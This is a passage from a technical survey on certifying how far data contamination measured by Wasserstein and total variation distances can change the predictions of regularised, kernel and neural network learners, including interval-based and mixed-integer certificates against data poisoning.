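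The estimate converges more slowly when the density is low in places. If the density falls linearly to zero at some point, Liu and colleagues prove only a rate of (ln n/n)^(1/4). At that rate, ignoring the logarithm, cutting the error to a quarter takes 256 times as many records, compared with 16 times when the density stays above λ. For a normal distribution, the sampling error is infinite at every n because no finite sample covers the unbounded tails.

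### Sampling error across a gap

Suppose half the clean data lie at 0 and half at 10. One clean sample of 100 records splits 50/50 between the two points, and another splits 53/47. Matching the samples requires moving three records a distance of 10, so W_∞ = 10 even though neither sample is contaminated, while W_1 = 0.03 × 10 = 0.3.

Such a mismatch is normal. Two independent samples of 100 have the same split only about 6% of the time, so W_∞ is 10 for about 94% of pairs. With 10,000 records in each sample, the splits agree even less often, only 0.6% of the time. W_1, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang (2024), in *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions*, use a similar two-point example to explain why W_p between samples converges more slowly as p grows, and they note that W_∞ does not converge.

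Jylhä and Rajala (2015), in *L^∞ estimates in optimal mass transportation*, prove that if P has a closed and bounded support, a small W_1 distance from P to any distribution on that support guarantees a small W_∞ distance exactly when the support is connected. Their proof replaces each long move with a chain of short ones, as in the earlier example of uniform data on an interval. Let b(r) be the smallest clean mass in any ball of radius r centred on the support. If the support is connected and some coupling moves less than b(r)/2 of the mass a distance of r or more, then W_∞ ≤ 17r. If the support has gaps but can be crossed in steps of at most s, the bound becomes 17r + s. In the cluster example, s = 10 and r can be arbitrarily small, so the bound gives 10, which is the true value.

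An analyst who knows the clusters can match each cluster separately and treat the difference in proportions as replacement. In the example, this gives a displacement of zero and a replaced fraction of 3%. An analyst can also split the trusted sample at random into two halves and compute W_∞ between them. If the halves are 10 apart, a distance of 10 between the reference and observed samples is no evidence of contamination.

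### Why high dimension makes the estimate large

If W_∞(P, P_n) = r, every part of P's support lies within r of a sample record. Suppose P is uniform on a cube with side length 1. The n balls of radius r around the records must then cover the cube, so their total volume is at least 1. With V_m for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions,

r ≥ (n·V_m)^(−1/m).

This lower bound holds for every sample and has no unknown constant.

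| Coordinates | Smallest possible W_∞(P, P_n), n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.0062 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

With 100 coordinates, increasing the number of records a thousandfold lowers the bound by only 7%. Rounding every coordinate to the nearest 0.1 moves a record by at most 0.5, which is far below the sampling error even with a million records. Anyone who knows how the data were rounded can calculate the radius of 0.5, but no feasible comparison of samples could certify it.

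Modeling the data as uniform on a cube is pessimistic, because real records often lie near a surface of much lower dimension. For W_p with finite p, *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) restates a bound whose rate depends on this intrinsic dimension instead of the number of coordinates. But according to *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (2026), Wasserstein confidence intervals often need too many samples to be practical and involve constants that are difficult to compute.

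### The norm, the scale and the price of a label

All these distances depend on how one measures a move's length. Rounding a record's 100 measurements to whole units can move it by 5 in Euclidean distance, but by at most 0.5 in the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change in any measurement. *Fast Wasserstein rates for estimating probability distributions of probabilistic graphical models* (2025) uses the maximum norm and remarks that the choice matters only up to constants. That is reasonable in a study of rates, but a factor of ten can make a guarantee vacuous.

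The stability constant must use the same norm as the radius. If a function g equals a single measurement, its slope is 1 in either norm. The Euclidean bound on its change under rounding is 5, and the maximum-norm bound is 0.5, which is exact. If g instead sums all 100 measurements with weight 0.1 each, its slope is 1 in the Euclidean norm and 10 in the maximum norm, and both bounds are 5. The maximum norm suits rounding because it allows exactly the changes that rounding can make. The choice of norm also affects which classifier adversarial training produces, as a later section explains.

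Scaling matters most when features have different units. Suppose ages are wrong by at most 1 year and incomes by at most 500 euros. In raw units the Euclidean radius is about 500, which also allows an age to be wrong by 500 years. Dividing each feature by its largest possible error and using the maximum norm gives a radius of 1 and limits age errors to 1 year again.

The scale used for standardising should not be estimated from the contaminated data, because contamination inflates it and makes the shifts look much smaller. In the running example, shifting 1% of the labels by 50 raises the standard deviation of the labels from 0.8 to 5.1. The shift is 62.5 standard deviations of the clean labels but only 9.7 of the observed labels.

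Class labels have no natural distance from the features, so the analyst has to set a price κ for changing one:

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ if y ≠ y′, and ‖x − x′‖ otherwise.

Under W_1, the distance grows with the fraction of labels flipped, so flipping 1% of them adds 0.01κ. Under W_∞, the fraction does not matter. If κ is greater than the radius w, no coupling within the radius can change any label, and if κ is at most w, the ball contains the distribution in which every label is wrong. No value of κ can therefore represent just a few annotation mistakes. When some labels may be wrong, it is better to set κ above w and count the mislabelled records as replacements. Numerical labels avoid this problem because they can change by small amounts. In the running example, the radius of 0.1 assumes that one unit of label error counts as much as one unit of movement in x.

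## Bounding predictions of regularised learners

For learners whose average loss curves upward in the parameters, the stability constant K is the amount the loss gradient changes when a data point moves, divided by the curvature of the average loss. Regularisation lowers K because a penalty on large parameters adds curvature.

### The theorem and its proof

Write F(θ) = E_P[ℓ(Z; θ)] for the average loss on clean data and F̃(θ) for the average loss on observed data. The theorem makes two assumptions:

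- F̃ is *γ-strongly convex*. For all θ and θ′, F̃(θ) ≥ F̃(θ′) + ∇F̃(θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖², so F̃ rises above each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ.
- The gradient in the parameters is *β-Lipschitz in the data point*. For all z and z′, ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β·d(z, z′).

Then

‖θ(P) − θ(P̃)‖ ≤ (β/γ)·W_1(P, P̃) ≤ (β/γ)·W_∞(P, P̃).

The proof takes four steps. Write θ for θ(P) and θ̃ for θ(P̃).

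1. Apply the strong convexity inequality from θ to θ̃ and from θ̃ to θ, and add the results. The values of F̃ cancel, which leaves (∇F̃(θ) − ∇F̃(θ̃))·(θ − θ̃) ≥ γ‖θ − θ̃‖².
2. Since θ̃ minimises F̃, ∇F̃(θ̃) = 0. The left side is then at most ‖∇F̃(θ)‖·‖θ − θ̃‖, so γ‖θ − θ̃‖ ≤ ‖∇F̃(θ)‖.
3. Since θ minimises F, ∇F(θ) = 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. For any coupling π of P and P̃, ∇F̃(θ) = ∇F̃(θ) − ∇F(θ) = E_π[∇ℓ(Z̃; θ) − ∇ℓ(Z; θ)]. The length of this vector is at most β·E_π[d(Z, Z̃)].
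4. The best coupling gives ‖∇F̃(θ)‖ ≤ β·W_1(P, P̃). Combining this with step 2 and dividing by γ proves the first inequality. The second holds because W_1 ≤ W_∞.

If the learner restricts the parameters to a convex set, the gradient can be nonzero at a minimiser on the boundary. The optimality conditions are then the inequalities ∇F(θ)·(θ̃ − θ) ≥ 0 and ∇F̃(θ̃)·(θ − θ̃) ≥ 0, and the same argument works because they have the signs it needs.

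This argument comes from Perdomo and colleagues, who study models that change the data they predict, as when a bank makes default more likely by charging a borrower a high interest rate. They assume that the W_1 distance between the data distributions produced by two models is at most a constant c times the distance between the models' parameters. They conclude that retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most c·β/γ. Their proof uses the assumption about c only to bound W_1, so leaving W_1 in the bound gives the theorem for any two distributions. They also require the gradient to be Lipschitz in θ, but this inequality doesn't need it.

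Perdomo and colleagues assume strong convexity at every data point, but the proof needs it only for the average loss. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the assumption in the same way. The difference matters for squared loss with several features, because the loss on one record is flat in every direction perpendicular to that record's inputs, while an average over varied records can curve in all directions.

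Swapping P and P̃ in the proof gives a version that is often easier to use, in which γ is the curvature of F and the Lipschitz condition has to hold only at θ(P̃), the model the analyst has already fitted. The theorem also applies directly to finite datasets. If contamination moved n records by an average of ρ, then the W_1 distance between the two empirical distributions is at most ρ. The bound then compares the fitted model with the one the n original records would have produced, so it involves no sampling error.

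Without strong convexity, tiny contamination can move the minimiser from one end of the parameter range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1. The minimiser is −1 if every label is 0.001 and 1 if every label is −0.001. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge even when the loss is not convex, under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. That result concerns feedback and does not bound the effect of a fixed contamination. A later section analyses neural networks by following the steps of gradient descent.

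A weaker bound is available when the loss has corners, so that its gradient jumps. The hinge loss of the classical support vector machine is an example. Suppose F and F̃ are both γ-strongly convex and the loss itself changes by at most L per unit of distance between data points. Since each model minimises its own average loss,

F(θ̃) ≥ F(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖² and F̃(θ) ≥ F̃(θ̃) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖².

Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives γ‖θ − θ̃‖² ≤ 2L·W_1, so the parameters differ by at most √(2L·W_1/γ). With L = 1, γ = 0.5 and W_1 = 0.01, this bound is 0.2. The main theorem with β = 1 would give 0.02.

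### From parameters to predictions

A linear model predicts θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features of the input x. Its prediction at x therefore changes by at most

‖φ(x)‖·‖θ − θ̃‖ ≤ (β/γ)·‖φ(x)‖·W_1(P, P̃).

A single bound on the parameters therefore gives a prediction bound at every input, and this prediction bound grows with the feature norm ‖φ(x)‖. For a nonlinear model, the largest slope of the prediction with respect to θ replaces ‖φ(x)‖.

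The general bound can be loose because it combines the largest sensitivity of any record with the smallest curvature in any direction. Ridge regression allows an exact calculation if contamination moves only the labels. Let the penalty be ½r‖θ‖² and let H = E[φ(X)φ(X)ᵀ] + rI, where I is the identity matrix. Moving the label at input X by δ(X) changes the prediction at x by

E[c_x(X)·δ(X)], where c_x(X) = φ(x)ᵀH⁻¹φ(X).

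The weight that the prediction at x gives to a label at X is c_x(X). If contamination moves each label by at most w, the prediction changes most when every label moves by w in the direction of its weight's sign. The change is then exactly w·E|c_x(X)|. An analyst can compute this from the observed inputs, because this kind of contamination does not change the inputs.

### The running example

In the running example, the gradient at a record is (x² + 0.5)θ − xy. Because x is 1 or −1, the average loss has curvature γ = 1.5. If only labels move, moving a label by one unit changes the gradient by |x| = 1, so β = 1 and K = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667.

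Shifting every label by 0.1, up at x = 1 and down at x = −1, raises the average of xy from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises the slope from 0.533 to 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. Shifting 1% of the labels by 50 in the same directions adds 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 to the original average of xy, which raises the slope to 1.3/1.5 = 0.867.

| Contamination | Actual change in slope | Bound from W_1 | Bound from W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
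| Every label shifted by 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1% of labels shifted by 50 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33.3 |

The W_1 bound is exact in both rows. In the second row, the W_∞ bound is a hundred times too large because it also covers the case where every label shifts by 50.

Even an exact worst-case bound can be a poor guide to the effect of a particular fault. If a miscalibrated instrument raises every label by 0.1, the average of xy stays at 0.8 and the slope doesn't change, even though the bound is still 0.067.

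### When the Wasserstein-infinity distance is needed

When the gradient is Lipschitz over the whole range of possible data, the W_1 bound is at least as good as the other. It is much better when a small fraction of the data moves far, as in the second row of the table. But the calculation above kept the inputs fixed. If they can move too, the product xy in the gradient has no global Lipschitz constant, and a small W_1 distance gives no bound.

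Suppose contamination moves one record in a million from (1, 0.8) to (1000, 100,000) and leaves the rest unchanged. Records move by only 0.1 on average. The average of xy rises from 0.8 to 100.8, while E[x²] + 0.5 rises from 1.5 to 2.5, so the slope rises from 0.533 to about 40.

A W_∞ limit rules this out by keeping every record near its original position, where a local Lipschitz constant is enough. Suppose each record's input and label can both move, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1 in total. At the clean slope, the gradient changes by at most 1.17 per unit of distance. Every observed input has absolute value at least 0.9, so the curvature is at least 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31. The slope therefore changes by at most 1.17 × 0.1/1.31 = 0.089. The actual worst case is about 0.069.

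For squared loss, a limit on W_2 would also be enough, since the change in the gradient grows no faster than the square of the displacement when the displacement is long. *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2024) handles such gradients with the *Fortet–Mourier metric*, which is similar to W_1 but gives more weight to moves far from the origin. It compares averages of functions whose slope may grow like ‖z‖^(p−1), where p sets the rate of growth. If all records lie within R ≥ 1 of the origin both before and after contamination, this metric is at most R^(p−1)·W_1. When the clean data are bounded, a limit on W_∞ gives such an R.

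A W_∞ limit can also give a smaller bound where the gradient is globally Lipschitz. Under this limit, the analyst can average the sensitivity over records, as in the exact formula for ridge regression, whereas under a W_1 limit all the movement might fall on the most sensitive records. Suppose 1% of the inputs in the running example are 10 or −10 and the rest are 1 or −1. The average size of an input is then 1.09, and the curvature is 1.99 + 0.5 = 2.49. If no label moves more than 0.1, the slope changes by at most 0.1 × 1.09/2.49 = 0.044. If only the average move is limited to 0.1, contamination can shift the labels of the records with inputs of 10 or −10 by 10 each and change the slope by 0.40.

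Some guarantees must cover each displaced record as well as the model. For example, a bank might store a customer's income incorrectly, then use that value both to train the model and to make the customer's prediction. In the running example, the error in that prediction is at most |θ̃|·|x̃ − x| + |θ̃ − θ|·|x|. The theorem bounds the second term for every customer, but bounding the first requires a maximum displacement. Even if records moved by only 0.1 on average, this customer's record may have moved much further.

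### Kernel methods

Kernel methods extend linear models to curved functions. The kernel k(x, x′) represents each input x by a feature vector Φ(x), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is k(x, x′). The corresponding *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* contains the functions f whose value at x is the inner product of f with Φ(x). The learner picks the f that minimises

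E_P[L(Y, f(X))] + λ‖f‖².

Let κ² be the largest value of k(x, x), which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ κ·‖f − f̃‖ at every x, so a bound on the function-space norm ‖f − f̃‖ limits how much any prediction can change. If the kernel is bounded, this limit doesn't grow with distance from the training data, unlike the limit for a linear model.

The penalty contributes curvature 2λ whatever the data look like. Suppose the loss is convex and its slope in the prediction is at most M. The gradient at a record is then Φ(x) times a number between −M and M, so its norm is at most κM. Replacing a share TV(P, P̃) of the mass changes the average gradient by at most 2κM·TV(P, P̃). Dividing by 2λ and multiplying by κ to pass to predictions gives

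|f_P(x) − f_P̃(x)| ≤ (κ²M/λ)·TV(P, P̃) for every x.

Christmann, Xiang and Zhou (2017), in *Total stability of kernel methods*, prove the function-space version of this for every positive λ, assuming a bounded, continuous kernel. Their theorem also allows the two learners to use different kernels if one function space contains the other. Without that condition, a second theorem bounds predictions directly, but only if the loss has a Lipschitz derivative and λ exceeds ½κ² times the derivative's Lipschitz constant. For logistic loss and a Gaussian kernel, λ must exceed 1/8. They report being unable to extend the second theorem to all positive λ.

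Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, remove both restrictions, covering every positive λ, unrelated kernels, and non-differentiable losses such as the hinge loss. Their constant for a change in the distribution matches the one above, but they define total variation as twice the value used here, so their bound is twice as large when the kernel stays the same.

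Neither theorem requires the labels to have a finite mean. Both papers subtract the loss of the zero prediction, L(y, 0), from L(y, f(x)). This doesn't change the minimiser where one already exists, and it keeps the average finite even for Cauchy-distributed labels, where W_1 can be infinite.

For displaced data, the same proof works with W_1 if the features Φ(x) do not change too quickly with x. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)), moving an input by t moves its features by at most t/s, so a narrow kernel makes the model more sensitive to displaced inputs.

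Zhang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for random samples. They compare the distribution of the function trained on a clean sample with that of the function trained on a contaminated sample, and show that the W_1 distance between the two is at most a constant times W_1(P, P̃). The bound has no term for sampling error because one can imagine drawing the clean and contaminated records in pairs from the best coupling of P and P̃. The result requires the contaminated records to be independent draws from P̃, and an adversary who inspects the whole dataset may violate this condition.

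One version of the theorem allows non-convex losses that are twice continuously differentiable, provided the data are bounded and the solution is locally unique and stable. Its constant comes from a covering argument and has no formula, so it cannot give a numerical guarantee. A second version, for convex losses with a Lipschitz derivative, has a more explicit constant and applies once the sample is large enough. That constant contains 1/λ times a factor that grows with an upper bound on the norm of f. This bound must exceed a multiple of 1/√λ, so the constant can grow as fast as λ^(−3/2) as λ shrinks.

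To compare the two kinds of bound, we replace squared loss in the running example with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. The clean slope is still 0.533, because all clean errors are below 1. Here κ = 1, M = 1, and the penalty corresponds to λ = 0.25. The bounds below use only the curvature of the penalty, 0.5, because the Huber loss has no curvature for errors above 1.

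| Contamination | Actual change in slope | Bound from W_1 | Bound from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label shifted by 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1% of labels shifted by 50 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.04 |

The bound of 4 is vacuous because, with this loss and penalty, every dataset on these inputs gives a slope between −2 and 2, so two slopes can differ by at most 4. Shifting 1% of the labels changed the slope by 0.333 under squared loss, and a bounded gradient reduces that change to 0.005. A later section covers clipping labels, which has a similar effect.

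Köhler and Christmann extend their bound to large datasets split into regions, with a separate kernel model in each. The bound then depends on the worst region. If contamination replaces 1% of all records, and all the replaced records lie in a region with 5% of the data, then 20% of that region's training set is contaminated.

If contamination also moves the boundaries between regions, no useful bound can hold for every prediction. In Köhler and Christmann's example, labels jump from about −1 to about 1 at x = 0. Moving the boundary between two local models from 0 to 0.05 changes some predictions by about 0.95, although the average change is about 0.06.

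### The cost of regularisation

In the running example, removing the penalty raises K only from 0.667 to 1, because the inputs already give the loss curvature. The bound fails when the inputs hardly vary in some direction. Suppose two independent inputs take the values a = ±1 and b = ±0.01, and clean labels follow y = 0.8a + 0.8b. The learner uses squared loss with the penalty ½r‖θ‖², and we want its prediction at a = b = 1, where the correct answer is 1.6. Labels may shift by up to 0.1.

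| Penalty r | Error of the clean prediction | Largest change from contamination | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,414 |
| 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 129 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.099 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.091 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.067 | 0.28 |

With no penalty, the learner infers the effect of b from labels that differ by only 0.016 between the two values of b. Contamination can change that difference by 0.2, which changes the estimated effect by 10. The theorem's bound is even larger because it combines the curvature in the direction of b, which is only 0.0001 when r = 0, with the much larger sensitivity in the direction of a.

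A stronger penalty reduces the effect of contamination but increases *bias*, the error the learner makes even on clean data. The worst total error is the sum of the two, and it is smallest, at about 0.90, near r = 0.01. Raising r to 0.5 makes the guarantee much tighter but increases the worst total error to 1.13.

With a single input, the worst-case error in the slope is smallest with either no penalty or an arbitrarily large one. For inputs ±s, clean labels ±αs and penalty r, the slope can be wrong by up to (αr + sw)/(s² + r) when labels shift by up to w. This error increases with r if w is smaller than αs, and decreases if w is larger. In the running example, w = 0.1 and αs = 0.8, so the worst-case error is smallest with no penalty, at 0.1. A penalty of 0.5 reduces the largest change that contamination can cause in the slope from 0.1 to 0.067, but it raises the worst-case error to 0.333.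 Anyone judging a bound on this change should therefore also ask how accurate the model trained on clean data is.

For kernel methods, the conflict between stability and bias grows with the sample size n, because λ must shrink towards zero for them to learn the best possible predictor. If λ = 1/√n and κ = M = 1, the bound for replacing 1% of the records is 1 at n = 10,000 and 10 at n = 1,000,000. With this λ, the bound stays fixed only if the number of replaced records grows in proportion to √n.

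Part of this growth reflects a real loss of stability. On a fixed dataset with distinct inputs, a Gaussian kernel model fits every label exactly in the limit as λ goes to zero. In that limit, changing one label by 50 changes the prediction at that input by 50, even though the total variation distance between the two datasets is only 1/n. Zhang and colleagues show that the model can remain continuous in the data distribution as λ goes to zero if the unpenalised problem has a unique solution, but they give no rate.

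Contamination can also affect λ if the learner chooses it by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out parts of the training data. Köhler and Christmann's bound includes the term κ²M·|λ − λ̃|/min(λ, λ̃)² for a change from λ to λ̃. With κ = M = 1, a change from 0.1 to 0.12 adds 2 to the bound, compared with 0.1 for replacing 1% of the records at λ = 0.1.

Christmann and colleagues give a bound that is often smaller for losses with a Lipschitz derivative. It limits the change in f to half the relative change in λ multiplied by the sum of the norms of the two fitted functions. If both norms are about 1, the same change in λ adds only 0.2. Fixing λ before seeing the data, or choosing it on trusted records, removes the term.

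## Bounding predictions of neural networks

The bounds for regularised learners require the average loss to have a single minimiser that moves little when the data change little. The loss of a neural network usually has many minimisers, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting parameters and on every later step. Adding a penalty on the parameters makes the bounds apply again only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the most negative curvature of the loss.

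### Why the minimiser can jump

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the problem. It predicts a·max(0, bx), where a and b are its parameters and max(0, ·) is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU) that many networks use. We fit it to the running example's data without a penalty. If b is positive, the network predicts 0 at x = −1 and can fit the label 0.8 at x = 1 exactly. If b is negative, it can fit the label −0.8 at x = −1 exactly and predicts 0 at x = 1. Both solutions have an average loss of 0.16.

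Raising the label at x = 1 by 0.001 makes the solution with positive b slightly better, and lowering the label by 0.001 makes the other solution better. The best network's prediction at x = 1 therefore jumps between 0.801 and 0 when one label changes by 0.002. The same jump occurs for smaller changes, so no stability constant can bound it.

Gradient descent from a fixed start is more stable here. When training starts at a = b = 0.1, only the record at x = 1 affects the parameters, and the final prediction is close to 0.8 whether or not the label has moved slightly. When training starts at a = b = −0.1, it ends at the other solution in both cases. For networks, it therefore makes sense to define the fitted model as the output of a particular training run, with a given start and sequence of steps, and to ask how far contamination can move the parameters from the path they would otherwise follow.

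### Following two training runs

Suppose we run gradient descent on the clean data and on the observed data, with the same initial parameters and step size η. Let θ_t and θ̃_t be the respective parameters after t steps, and let e(t) = ‖θ̃_t − θ_t‖ be the distance between them. As before, F and F̃ are the average losses, and β limits how fast the gradient changes when a data point moves. The *smoothness* L limits how fast the gradient changes with the parameters: ‖∇F(θ) − ∇F(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖.

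Each step subtracts η times the gradient, so

θ̃_{t+1} − θ_{t+1} = (θ̃_t − θ_t) − η·(∇F̃(θ̃_t) − ∇F(θ_t)).

Adding and subtracting ∇F(θ̃_t) splits the difference in gradients in two. The part ∇F̃(θ̃_t) − ∇F(θ̃_t) compares the two datasets at the same parameters, and the coupling argument from the convex theorem limits it to βw. The part ∇F(θ̃_t) − ∇F(θ_t) compares two parameter vectors on the same data, so it is at most L·e(t). Therefore

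e(t+1) ≤ (1 + ηL)·e(t) + ηβw.

The gap starts at zero, and applying the inequality t times gives

e(t) ≤ (βw/L)·((1 + ηL)^t − 1).

With η = 0.01, L = β = 1 and w = 0.001, the bound is about 0.0017 after 100 steps and about 21 after 1,000. If no gradient is longer than 1, each run can move at most 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 from the start in 1,000 steps. Two runs can therefore be at most 20 apart, so a bound of 21 is vacuous.

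Curvature makes the difference. If the average loss is convex and η is at most 2/L, a gradient step never moves two parameter vectors farther apart, and the factor 1 + ηL becomes 1. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and η is at most 1/L, each step brings them closer:

e(t+1) ≤ (1 − ηγ)·e(t) + ηβw, so e(t) ≤ (βw/γ)·(1 − (1 − ηγ)^t).

This never exceeds βw/γ, which is the bound of the convex theorem.

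| Average loss | Bound after 100 steps | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption beyond smoothness | 0.0017 | 21 | about 10^40 |
| Convex | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Strongly convex, γ = 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Cleaner data help little in the top row. The bound passes 1 after about 700 steps with w = 0.001, and after about 930 with w = 0.0001. A smaller step size doesn't help either if training then needs proportionally more steps, because the bound's growth depends almost entirely on the product ηLt.

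The recursion is probably far too pessimistic for most training runs. Two runs separate by the full factor 1 + ηL only where the loss has downward curvature L. If the downward curvature is at most m everywhere between them, m can replace L in the formula as long as η is at most 1/L. With m = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 steps falls from 21 to 0.017. Proving a value for m is hard because one of the two runs is unknown, so m has to bound the downward curvature everywhere that run might go. For ReLU networks even L may not exist, because the gradient can jump when a unit switches on. A useful certificate has to follow the actual computation more closely.

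### Displacement in a finite dataset

Computed certificates make assumptions about lists of records, which need translating into distances. The W_∞ distance between two sets of n records comes from a one-to-one pairing of the records. The datasets of n records in the W_∞ ball of radius w are therefore exactly those obtained by moving each point by at most w, ignoring the order of the records.

The order of the records can matter when training a network. Each training step usually uses a *mini-batch*, a small group of records, and the certificates below assume that every record keeps its place in the sequence. In the four-point example where the 0 became 4, W_∞ is 1. A certificate for moves of up to 1 covers this change if each step uses all the data, but not if the steps use mini-batches in a fixed order, because the record that was 0 has moved by 4.

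The analyst can compute a certificate from the observed data alone, covering training on any dataset within distance w of it. Because the distance is symmetric, this includes the clean dataset whenever the observed data is within w of the clean data.

### Enclosing every model that training could reach

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) runs ordinary training while tracking a set that contains every parameter vector reachable under the permitted data changes. It extends the 2024 interval method mentioned in the introduction and allows up to k records to change. In the displacement version, each feature of a changed record may move by at most w and each label by at most ν. Setting k to the batch size lets every record move, which is the W_∞ case with features measured in the maximum norm.

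The fastest version stores one interval for each parameter. At the start every interval has zero width. Each training step then does the following:

1. Run every record through the network with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a lower and an upper limit.
2. Work backwards through the network in the same way to get limits on each record's gradient, once with the record as it stands and once with the permitted changes.
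3. For each parameter, add up the upper limits for the unchanged records, then add the k largest increases that changing a record could cause. Do the same for the lower limits, and divide by the batch size.
4. Subtract the step size times the largest possible gradient from the lower end of the parameter's interval, and the step size times the smallest from the upper end.

To certify a prediction, the analyst runs the test input through the network with the final intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the data can alter the prediction.

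Under free replacement, training must clip every coordinate of each record's gradient to lie between −c and c, because an arbitrary record can have an arbitrarily large gradient. The upper limit assumes that contamination removes the k records with the smallest gradients and adds k records with gradient c. The guarantee covers only a model trained with the same clipping.

All these guarantees hold for a fixed initialization, data order and choice of training settings. The calculation allows k changes in every batch, but the guarantee covers only k changes in the whole dataset, since all of them might fall in the same batch.

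### How loose the intervals are

Interval arithmetic loses information even when the exact answer is simple. In the running example, suppose gradient descent with η = 0.01 fits the ridge slope while every label may shift by up to 0.1. The possible slopes settle into an interval from 0.467 to 0.6, a width of 0.133. A high slope produces a high gradient, which pulls the slope back down, but the interval method treats the two as independent and combines the highest slope with the lowest gradient. It therefore cannot use strong convexity, and each step multiplies the existing width by 1.015 instead of the true factor of 0.985. After 100 steps, the computed width is 0.46 and the true width is 0.10. After 1,000 steps, the computed width is about 390,000.

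Sosnin and colleagues measured the loss on a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained a support vector machine with 10 parameters on 128 records for 14 steps and allowed one label to flip. The table gives the widths of the final intervals, summed over the parameters.

| Method | Total width | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, all 14 steps together | 207.7 | under 3 minutes |
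| Exact constraints, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact constraints, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Trying all 128 possible flips confirmed that the limits in the last row are exact, since some flip reaches each one. The interval method gives a range 22 times too wide. Computing each step exactly but passing only intervals between steps removes less than half of the excess width, so most of it comes from discarding information about which parameter values occur together.

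According to Sosnin and colleagues, interval-based guarantees often need large batches or few passes through the data. This explains the training settings in the larger experiments. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, they trained for only three steps, each using all 60,000 records.

| Task | Part trained | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use, about 2 million records | Whole network, one hidden layer of 50 units | Non-vacuous limits on squared error, even when every record may move slightly |
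| MNIST digits | Linear classifier on 32 derived features | Useful limits for small numbers of flipped labels |
| Retinal scans | Final dense layer of a small image network | Moving features by more than 0.02 in about 500 of 6,000 records per batch is enough to lower certified accuracy below that of the model before fine-tuning |
| Steering angles from camera images | Dense layers of a larger image network | Limits on squared error that widen quickly as the permitted label change grows |

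On the electricity data, wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees. The method typically needs less than twice the computation of ordinary training. In the retinal experiment, the certificate also covers *backdoors*, attacks that plant a pattern during training and add it to an input later to trigger an error. The problem here was the trained network's sensitivity to changes in its input. Even with no contaminated training data, allowing test inputs to change by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%.

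### Exact answers for very small models

A *mixed-integer program* optimises a quantity under constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes contamination, training and testing as one such program. Each training record has a variable equal to 0 or 1 that shows whether the record has changed. Other variables show whether each ReLU is on at each step. The parameters are also variables, so multiplying them by a layer's inputs gives quadratic constraints. The objective is the damage, such as the number of test errors.

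Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver's bound on all remaining solutions is a certificate. When the best attack found reaches that bound, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the certificate is still valid but may be loose.

The threat models are those of Abstract Gradient Training, except that replacement records must come from a bounded region. The formulation covers ReLU networks, but the experiments use only a single linear layer, trained on 80 to 320 records. With a limit of one hour per problem, the solver proved its answer optimal for up to five flipped labels on a dataset of 100 records. On a regression task with 320 records, the worst attack changed 50 labels by up to 0.5 and made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. Faster certificates gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% in all these settings, partly because the datasets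 are so small that a few records strongly affect the trained model.

Exact certification is unlikely to become fast in general. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every label and also gives a chosen test point the attacker's label. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, flipping two labels was enough to get a 0 classified as a 4.

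To scale up, the method splits the data into parts, solves each part exactly and adds the results. The sum never exceeds the true number of flips needed, because any set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works within each part. But this number assumes a classifier that fits every label, so it does not certify an ordinary learner, which might tolerate some misfit and change its prediction after fewer flips.

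### Voting among many models

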